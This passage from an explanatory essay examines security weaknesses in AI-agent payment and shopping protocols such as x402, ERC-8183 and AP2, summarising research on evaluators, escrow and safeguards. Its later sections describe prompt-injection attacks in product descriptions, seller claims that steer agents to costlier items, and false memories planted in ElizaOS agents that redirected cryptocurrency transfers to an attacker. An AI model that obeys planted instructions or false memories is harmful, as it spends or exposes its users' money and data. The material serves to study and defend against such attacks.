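These results show that the weaknesses are real, but they do not measure how often they cause losses. The 5.18 percent figure, for example, assumes a 5 percent chance that the blockchain drops a payment, and Li, Wang and Wang saw no such reversals on the test network. They also found that a seller could use a tailored description to attract agents before any payment began.

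Operators have since reported duplicate-payment problems in real use. In one incident that Ling, Chen and colleagues cite, four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment. This is evidence of a malfunction, though not of deliberate theft. Blockchain records would not reveal such losses, because they show one valid payment but not how many times the server delivered.

Ling, Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on pricing. AI models often perform hidden reasoning that costs the seller money but does not appear in the answer. Suppose two answers look identical, but one costs the seller 1 cent to produce and the other 16 cents. A price P based only on the visible answer must be the same for both. The overcharge on the cheap answer and the shortfall on the expensive one, each expressed as a ratio, multiply to a fixed number:

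(P / 1) × (16 / P) = 16

At a price of 4 cents, a buyer of the cheap answer pays four times what it cost the seller, while the seller recovers only a quarter of the cost of the expensive one. Lowering the price reduces the overcharge but increases the seller's loss, and raising it does the reverse. The seller can instead charge for hidden reasoning, but then the buyer must trust the seller's count of how much was used.

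Many of the other weaknesses have simple fixes. Both groups recommend that the buyer's signature name the exact item, and that the server or facilitator record each payment before delivery so that it counts only once. Li, Wang and Wang also recommend that only the facilitator named by the buyer be able to submit the payment, and that web servers not store paid content. In their tests, waiting for 12 blocks brought unpaid deliveries close to zero, but it took about 25 seconds, which is far too long for many one-cent purchases.

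Ling, Chen and colleagues propose collecting payment for long AI answers in instalments, so that a buyer who disconnects leaves at most one instalment unpaid. Their combined defences added 28 milliseconds per request, and no attack succeeded in 500 trials. They infer that an attack would succeed at most 0.6 percent of the time. However, 100 of the 500 requests they describe were normal queries, and the same calculation without them gives 0.75 percent. The tests also did not cover attacks in which payment for one item is accepted for another. Preventing those attacks requires changing what buyers sign.

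### Guarantees lost between stages

bZx lost money when protocols that each followed their own rules were combined, and Aave's lenders suffered from a failure in a bridge they did not control. A job between agents also combines several parts, often from different developers: a registry, an agreement, an evaluator and an escrow. Sun, Xiong and colleagues list 17 properties that such a job may need.

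| Stage | Properties |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Extra identities bring no undue influence; agents can prove their claimed abilities; ratings are authentic and portable |
| Negotiation | Honest reporting pays; each party expects to benefit; payouts do not exceed the money put in; collusion does not pay; persuasive wording does not change decisions |
| Execution | Private information stays private; usage meters are accurate |
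| Verification | Accepted work meets the terms, and work that meets the terms can get accepted |
| Settlement | Payment on another network depends on acceptance; the job finishes on time; nobody gains unduly by controlling the order or content of messages |
| Dispute | Actions can be traced to those responsible; others can check the evidence; no group can take over the process |

Not every job needs all of these properties. Accurate metering, for instance, matters only if the price depends on usage. The verification row counts as one property with two parts, which Sun, Xiong and colleagues assess separately because a system can have one without the other. For example, an evaluator that never approves anything accepts no bad work, but it also keeps honest providers from getting paid.

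None of the 12 systems and standards compared fully established that accepted work meets the agreed terms. Seven established this with restrictions, such as extra trust or timing conditions, and five did not establish it at all. AP2 and x402 are among the five, but they were designed to authorise payments, not to judge work. A restricted guarantee can be enough if both parties accept its conditions. The result is therefore a reason not to treat these standards as complete protection, but it does not show that every job built on them is unsafe.

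A job passes the study's main test, guarantee closure, if each guarantee it needs exists and is used in every later decision that depends on it. Suppose an agent pays for a sorted list. If nobody can check the list, the job has a "hole". If a reliable checker rejects the list but the payment contract never reads the result, the job has a "break". A better checker would fix the hole but not the break.

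Sun, Xiong and colleagues applied this test to two simulated designs. The first paid as soon as the client authorised payment. If the work and payment were on the same network, the second also required an evaluator's receipt, which recorded the verdict and its supporting evidence. Each design handled four types of job, which differed in whether a program could check the work and whether payment took place on another network. They ran each of these eight combinations under 15 conditions, such as a silent evaluator or altered evidence, and seven sets of rules, making 840 runs in total.

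When a program could check the work, the design that paid on authorisation ignored valid evidence about it. When payment was on another network, both designs confirmed that the money had arrived but not that anyone had accepted the work. Making payment depend on the complete receipt prevented nine wrongful payments in each cross-network combination with checkable work.

Other repairs helped less. Letting the provider request an automatic check got some good work accepted after an evaluator did not respond, but five of 11 good submissions still had no usable acceptance. Of the 68 requirements assessed across the eight combinations with the repairs in place, only 16 were secure, 12 had holes and 40 remained unproven.

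They then repeated the sorting job with all 364 possible lists of up to five numbers drawn from −1, 0 and 1, which gave 11,648 further cases. The pattern of results was the same for every list, so the failures came from how the stages fitted together, not from the particular list used. However, sorting is much easier to check than translation. The simulations also assumed that the parties already knew each other and had a fixed price, which left out many problems of discovery and negotiation.

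Guarantees can also fail to carry over from one job to the next. ERC-8004 makes it optional to link feedback to completed work. Among the first 10,000 identities on Ethereum, Sun, Xiong and colleagues found 980 feedback records, 645 of them from one source. None of the 219 attached documents they could read contained an identifier for a particular job in the fields they searched. Harm from these missing links has so far appeared only in tests.

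### Evaluators as oracles

An escrow contract that pays for a translation has to rely on an evaluator's verdict because its code cannot assess the work, just as a lending contract has to rely on an oracle for the market price of ether. An evaluator that takes a bribe, makes a mistake or fails to act can cause losses much as a false price can.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues tested ERC-8183's escrow on a local blockchain, using jobs with a single correct answer. They deliberately included faulty and silent evaluators, so the results don't show how often real jobs fail.

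| Who decides | Bad submissions paid | Good submissions paid |
|---|---|---|
| The named evaluator alone | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The evaluator, with an automatic check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check that the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The check stopped all the bad payments, but some good work still went unpaid when the provider had to wait for the evaluator. Without that wait, good work was always paid. The provider still has to act before the deadline, because a refund closes the job.

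No such check exists for work that needs judgement. The researchers therefore asked 14 AI models to judge 120 answers to ordinary requests. Human raters had scored 48 as good enough and 72 as too weak. One small model approved 57 of the weak answers and did not approve 4 of the good ones. A larger model from the same family approved 19 weak answers but did not approve 19 good ones. The escrow followed the verdict in all 3,840 resulting settlements, even when the verdict was wrong.

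The experiment shows that an honest evaluator can release money for poor work even when no one attacks the evaluator. The human scores are only a reference, though, and a contract would normally define acceptable work more precisely.

More evaluators do not necessarily solve the problem, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. If n evaluators are equally accurate and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is ρ, their combined votes are worth about as much as those of this many independent evaluators:

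n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, seven evaluators are worth 1.75 independent ones, and no committee, however large, would be worth more than two. The voting rule also matters. When two models both had to approve an answer, they approved 17 of the 72 weak answers. Adding a third model reduced this to 13 if all three had to approve, but raised it to 34 if a majority was enough.

The case for bribery is still theoretical. An ERC-8183 evaluator need not post a deposit, so it mainly risks losing future business, which means little to someone who can return under a new identity. Sun, Xiong and colleagues calculate how large a deposit would have to be. If a false approval is worth g to the attacker, t evaluators must approve, and each has a probability q of losing its deposit for a false vote, the deposit must exceed

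g / (t × q)

An attacker who stands to gain $900 might need three evaluators to approve the work. If each evaluator has a 30 percent chance of being penalized, each must deposit more than $1,000. With smaller deposits, the attacker could compensate all three for their expected losses and still profit. For a translation, a false vote may be so hard to prove that the chance of a penalty is close to zero, and then no realistic deposit is large enough.

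ERC-8183 can record an approval without recording enough about the work to show whether the approval was right. An honest job and a corrupt one could therefore leave the same public record, so a lack of documented bribery cases would be weak evidence that bribery isn't happening.

### Repairs and the trust they require

Li, Wang and colleagues designed A402 to make payment, execution and delivery a single exchange. Like the auctioneer proposed in *Conditional Recall*, it relies on secure hardware. The buyer's money sits in a payment channel, which lets two parties exchange many signed payments and record only the opening and final balances on the blockchain. The vault, a program running in secure hardware, manages the channel for the buyer.

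The provider also runs the service in secure hardware. When the work is done, the hardware encrypts the result with a secret key and sends it to the vault, along with a payment signature that is incomplete without the same key. The vault checks this and signs a conditional payment. To collect the money, the provider must complete the signature, which reveals the key and lets the vault decrypt the result.

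A prototype handled up to 2,875 requests per second, with a delay of around 350 milliseconds. If the vault stops working, either party can close the channel through the blockchain. The buyer might then submit an old balance that leaves out recent payments, so the provider has to watch for this and submit the newer one.

The design replaces trust in the seller with trust in the hardware and the manufacturer's system for proving what code is running. Li, Wang and colleagues exclude side channels, which leak secrets through signs such as timing or power use. A402 also can't prove that a program's output is good, only that the agreed program ran. A translation model could run exactly as promised and still mistranslate the manual.

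If the parties can define quality precisely, validated evidence can show whether the work meets their definition. For example, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can show that a list is sorted. The payment contract must then check that the proof is about the right job and the submitted result. The parties then do not need to trust an evaluator's judgement, but the proof may be too slow or expensive for a cheap service.

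| Repair | What it secures | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Payment signed for one item and accepted once | One payment buys one delivery of that item | The seller to deliver |
| A402 | Payment only for running the agreed program and delivering its result | The hardware, its manufacturer and the chosen program |
| Payment that requires a zero-knowledge proof | Work that meets a precisely stated condition | That the condition matches what the buyer wants |
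| Open challenge period before payment | Work that nobody successfully disputes | That a capable challenger is watching |
| Evaluators or jurors with deposits | Judgements that would be costly to corrupt | That others can prove misconduct and the evaluators do not share the same errors |

For objective jobs, the strongest of these options is a payment contract that lets the provider submit evidence and checks that evidence itself. This leaves little for a strategic mediator to exploit, although someone still has to include the transactions before the deadline.

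Jobs that require judgement are harder to protect. If evaluators lose money for approving bad work but not for rejecting good work, they have a reason to reject whenever they are unsure. An appeal could correct this, but it may cost more than a small job pays. A translation agent owed $50 would have little reason to spend $60 to prove the evaluator wrong.

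## When a person agrees through an AI agent

The company in the translation example gave its agent a goal and a budget, and the agent chose everything else, including the translator, the price and the evaluator. If the agent chose badly, the escrow contract would still receive a valid signature and treat the job as the company's own decision.

Traders face a milder version of this problem, because a slippage tolerance authorises any price up to a limit. But a trader still picks the token and the amount. Someone who asks an agent for "good running shoes under $120" leaves the agent to interpret "good", decide where to look and judge what sellers claim. A seller can influence the purchase at each of these steps, before anyone signs.

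### What a signed mandate can express

AP2, Google's protocol for authorising agents' purchases, records the user's approval in signed mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, released in April 2026. If the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and a separate approval screen shows it to them. The signatures cover that exact cart, so nobody can swap the items afterwards or use the payment for a different cart.

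A user who will be away signs an open mandate. It names the agent's key and sets constraints, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted sellers. The agent later signs the final purchase itself, and the other parties check that the purchase meets the constraints.

Software can check a price or a seller's identity, but not whether the shoes are good. If an $85 pair and a $118 pair would suit the user equally well, an agent that buys the $118 pair wastes $33 without breaking the $120 limit. Aviv and colleagues therefore require the parties to enforce the constraints, but do not assume that the constraints capture what the user wanted. They list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment.

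AP2's designers anticipated part of this. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) quotes AP2's security document as saying that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent reads. AP2 relies on constraints to limit the damage, but these work only if someone sets them. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for users who are present sets none, and an empty list of constraints never produces a violation. The agent also looks up payment methods before a cart exists, so no mandate can restrict that step.

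### How sellers can steer a purchase

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent with Gemini-2.5-Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent ranked one product first in all ten trials when its description contained planted instructions, and in none of ten trials without them. In six of the ten attacks, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In a separate attack, a malicious user got the agent to expose other customers' data in two of ten trials. The mandates remained valid throughout.

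Ten trials of a single request are enough to show that an attack can work, but too few to estimate precisely how often it does. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true success rate could be as low as 69 percent for the first attack and could range from 3 to 56 percent for the second.

Louck and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which the user was honest and the seller was not. They report these results for the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

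| Effect of the seller's text | Success rate | Detectable from the protocol's records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another user's payment details | 90% | Yes |
| The cart differs from what the user saw | 56% | Yes |
| The agent picks a more expensive product | 73.3% | No |

The first two attacks rely on planted instructions, which developers can train a model to refuse. The third needs only a factual claim, for example about which products are in stock. A good shopping agent should take stock into account, so it cannot ignore such claims, and it may have no way to check them. The persuasion property that Sun, Xiong and colleagues define would not help, because it only requires an agent to make the same decision when the same facts are worded differently.

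Factual claims worked on all 17 Google models in the study, but succeeded only 1.2 percent of the time on one of the two models from other companies. Louck and colleagues infer that developers can train models to resist, but neither a model's price nor its general ability predicted whether it would. Users therefore have little information to help them choose a resistant agent.

Ordinary sales language can also affect which product a model chooses. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two closely matched products and added one sentence to one product's description, such as a claim about how many customers had bought it. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With each of six added sentences, models chose the product at least 95 percent of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset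 the sentence ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. For $150 headphones, that is between $2.40 and $32.

Some of this influence is harmless, because a large number of past buyers can be real evidence of quality. The full set of sentences was tested only on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Still, sellers have an obvious reason to add a false sentence when doing so costs them nothing.

### The advantage of answering first

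*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets for restaurant meals or contractors' services, in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Some businesses used fake awards, false claims of popularity, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted most of it, although strongly worded planted instructions diverted some of Gemini's restaurant orders. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often redirected all their payments.

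Every model, including those that resisted manipulation, strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference but still chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third. Purchases also got worse when the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100. Customers' total benefit, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

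A business in such a market gains more from replying quickly than from improving its offer, much as a trader on Tron gains from a faster connection. The business can do this without lying or breaking a rule. A marketplace could remove the advantage by collecting offers for a fixed time and presenting them together, as a batch auction does with orders. Newer models may also compare offers more carefully than these 2025 models did.

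### False memories in trading agents

Agents that trade cryptocurrency can lose money faster, because nobody can reverse their transfers. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led study, examined ElizaOS, open-source software for building such agents. Agents built with it together managed more than $25 million.

ElizaOS stored an agent's past conversations in a memory shared across all its users and platforms. The researchers planted a false record in that memory through a chat on Discord. When another user later asked the agent on X to make a transfer, the agent sent the test currency to the attacker's address. This user's request was genuine, and the agent had the authority to make transfers.

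The researchers then tested four models on more than 150 blockchain tasks with over 500 attacks. Planting instructions in outside data almost never worked on the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded 55.1 percent of the time even against the most resistant model. Agents tend to trust their own history, so they treat a false memory as something the user has already approved. Telling the agents to ask for confirmation before a payment did not reliably stop the attacks. Retraining a smaller model cut the attack success rate from 85.1 to 1.7 percent, but only on simple, one-step tasks.

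In one test, an agent sent real ether on Ethereum's main network because of a request in a reply on X. The blockchain record confirms the transfer, but the researchers staged it with their own agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a milder case with real goods, in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Both cases are well documented, but neither involved a thief taking a customer's money.

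Reports of such thefts are hard to confirm from the blockchain alone. The blockchain records that an agent's wallet sent funds, but not what the owner had asked for or what the agent had read. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether someone manipulated the agent, someone stole the wallet's key, the owner made a mistake, or the transfer was a publicity stunt.

### When one side has the better agent

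*Project Deal* also tested what happens when agents differ in ability. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude models trade their belongings without approving individual deals. The company ran four versions of the market at once, but people exchanged goods in only one. Everyone in that version had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other versions, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

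For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and deals made by Opus were rated 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, and 11 of them preferred the results they got with Haiku.

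In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Sellers using weaker models accepted prices 9.5 percent lower on average than in deals where both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, and buyers using weaker models paid about 2 percent more. These figures come from only 39 cases, and property dominates the averages, so they may not apply to everyday purchases.

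A more capable model does not always get its user a better deal. In a simulation of supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini earned buyers an expected $2,782, compared with $2,059 for the far more capable GPT-5.2, even though GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal 15.4 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 tended to divide the gains more evenly. A user therefore needs to know how hard an agent will press for them as well as how capable it is, and *Project Deal* suggests that people cannot easily judge this from the results.

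The victim of a sandwich attack is in a similar position. The RATO trader's loss, for example, stayed within a limit the trader had signed, but the attacker's advantage came from seeing the order and controlling what happened immediately before and after it. Someone in a negotiation can refuse, wait or use a better agent.

But a better agent may not be worthwhile for small purchases. If it saves $2.45 on a deal but costs $3 more to run, the buyer is better off with the weaker one. A retailer can spread the cost of developing a strong agent over thousands of sales, as the operator of a sandwich bot spreads the bot's cost over thousands of attacks.

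People without an agent could also lose out if sellers raise prices for everyone to recover what they lose to agents. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in 30 simulated car-rental markets where half the customers had assistants. The assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers could not respond and $8.70 when they could. Customers without assistants paid $0.40 more on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the customers were also language models, and they read contract terms far more often than real people do.

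### Asking the person first

The simplest safeguard is to have the person approve each purchase. Huang and Xiao's results suggest that this can preserve most of an agent's benefit. Their simulated renters cancelled an unwanted add-on in time in 36 percent of rentals when acting alone, 93 percent when an assistant advised them, and 97 percent when the assistant could also cancel it for them. Real people may follow advice less diligently or approve whatever appears on the screen.

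Approval also works only if the screen shows the information the user needs to decide. A user who sees the $118 shoes but not the $85 pair has no reason to object. Louck and colleagues propose checks outside the model that compare the cart with the seller's listing and tie each lookup of payment details to the right user. In their tests, these checks blocked the first two attacks in the table without stopping any legitimate purchases. For the third, the system asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorise. A more expensive choice within the user's stated budget would presumably not require confirmation.

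Frequent approvals would defeat the purpose of very small payments. If a person's time is worth $20 an hour, a ten-second approval costs more than five cents, and an agent might pay only one cent to look up a word. Ling, Chen and colleagues call payment that depends on people a "structural bottleneck" for agents that buy many services.

### Spending caps

A cap limits the loss without requiring anyone's attention, but it has to cover total spending. An agent that may spend up to $5 at a time can still lose $1,000 in 200 payments. AP2 lets an agent reuse an open mandate only within the cumulative limits the user has set.

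The agent should not be the only safeguard enforcing the cap. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in nearly 12 percent of cases. Large budgets also seemed to make agents bargain less. Discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget level than at the most favourable one. Part of this gap arises because a buyer with little money can complete only cheap deals. But some agents revealed a large budget and then paid more than the list price. A user could avoid this by giving the agent a lower target price and letting the payment system enforce the real limit.

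### Time to cancel and someone to pay

A cooling-off period lets a buyer cancel after agreeing. This works for shoes that have not yet shipped, but not for data that the agent has already used. It also works badly for assets whose prices change. If a buyer could cancel a $100 token purchase within an hour, they would keep the token if it rose to $110 and return it if it fell to $90. The seller would bear the losses without sharing the gains, and so would charge more.

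Reversible payments have a similar drawback, because a dishonest buyer can use a service and then demand the money back. Someone also has to settle disputes, which brings back the problem of finding a reliable evaluator. A buyer whose agent was misled might not qualify for an ordinary refund, since the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The buyer would have to show that the seller's claim was false.

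Making the agent's operator liable would put the cost on a company that can test models before choosing one, which most users cannot do. Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Ordinary contract and consumer law still applies, but it may not settle how the model's developer, the agent's operator and the seller should share responsibility. A signed cart records the purchase but not the text that led the agent to buy, so a claim for compensation would require the operator to keep that text too. With open-source software such as ElizaOS, the operator may be the user who lost the money.

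The case for these safeguards is that a signature means more when the person saw the important choice, faced a limited loss and had some remedy if the agent was misled. That case is strongest for large or unusual purchases, where a mistake would do much more harm than a short delay.

The case against them is that they bring back much of what open protocols were meant to avoid. A seller who may have to return the money next month needs reserves and has a reason to check who its customers are. An operator who is liable for bad purchases will prefer sellers it already knows. Large companies can meet these demands more easily than a newcomer who wants to sell one-cent weather forecasts to any agent that asks.

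The safeguards can vary with the size of the payment. A user could let an agent spend up to $5 a day on small services without approval and require confirmation for anything above $50. Small purchases would keep most of their speed, though the agent could still waste the $5 or choose the worse of two products at $49.
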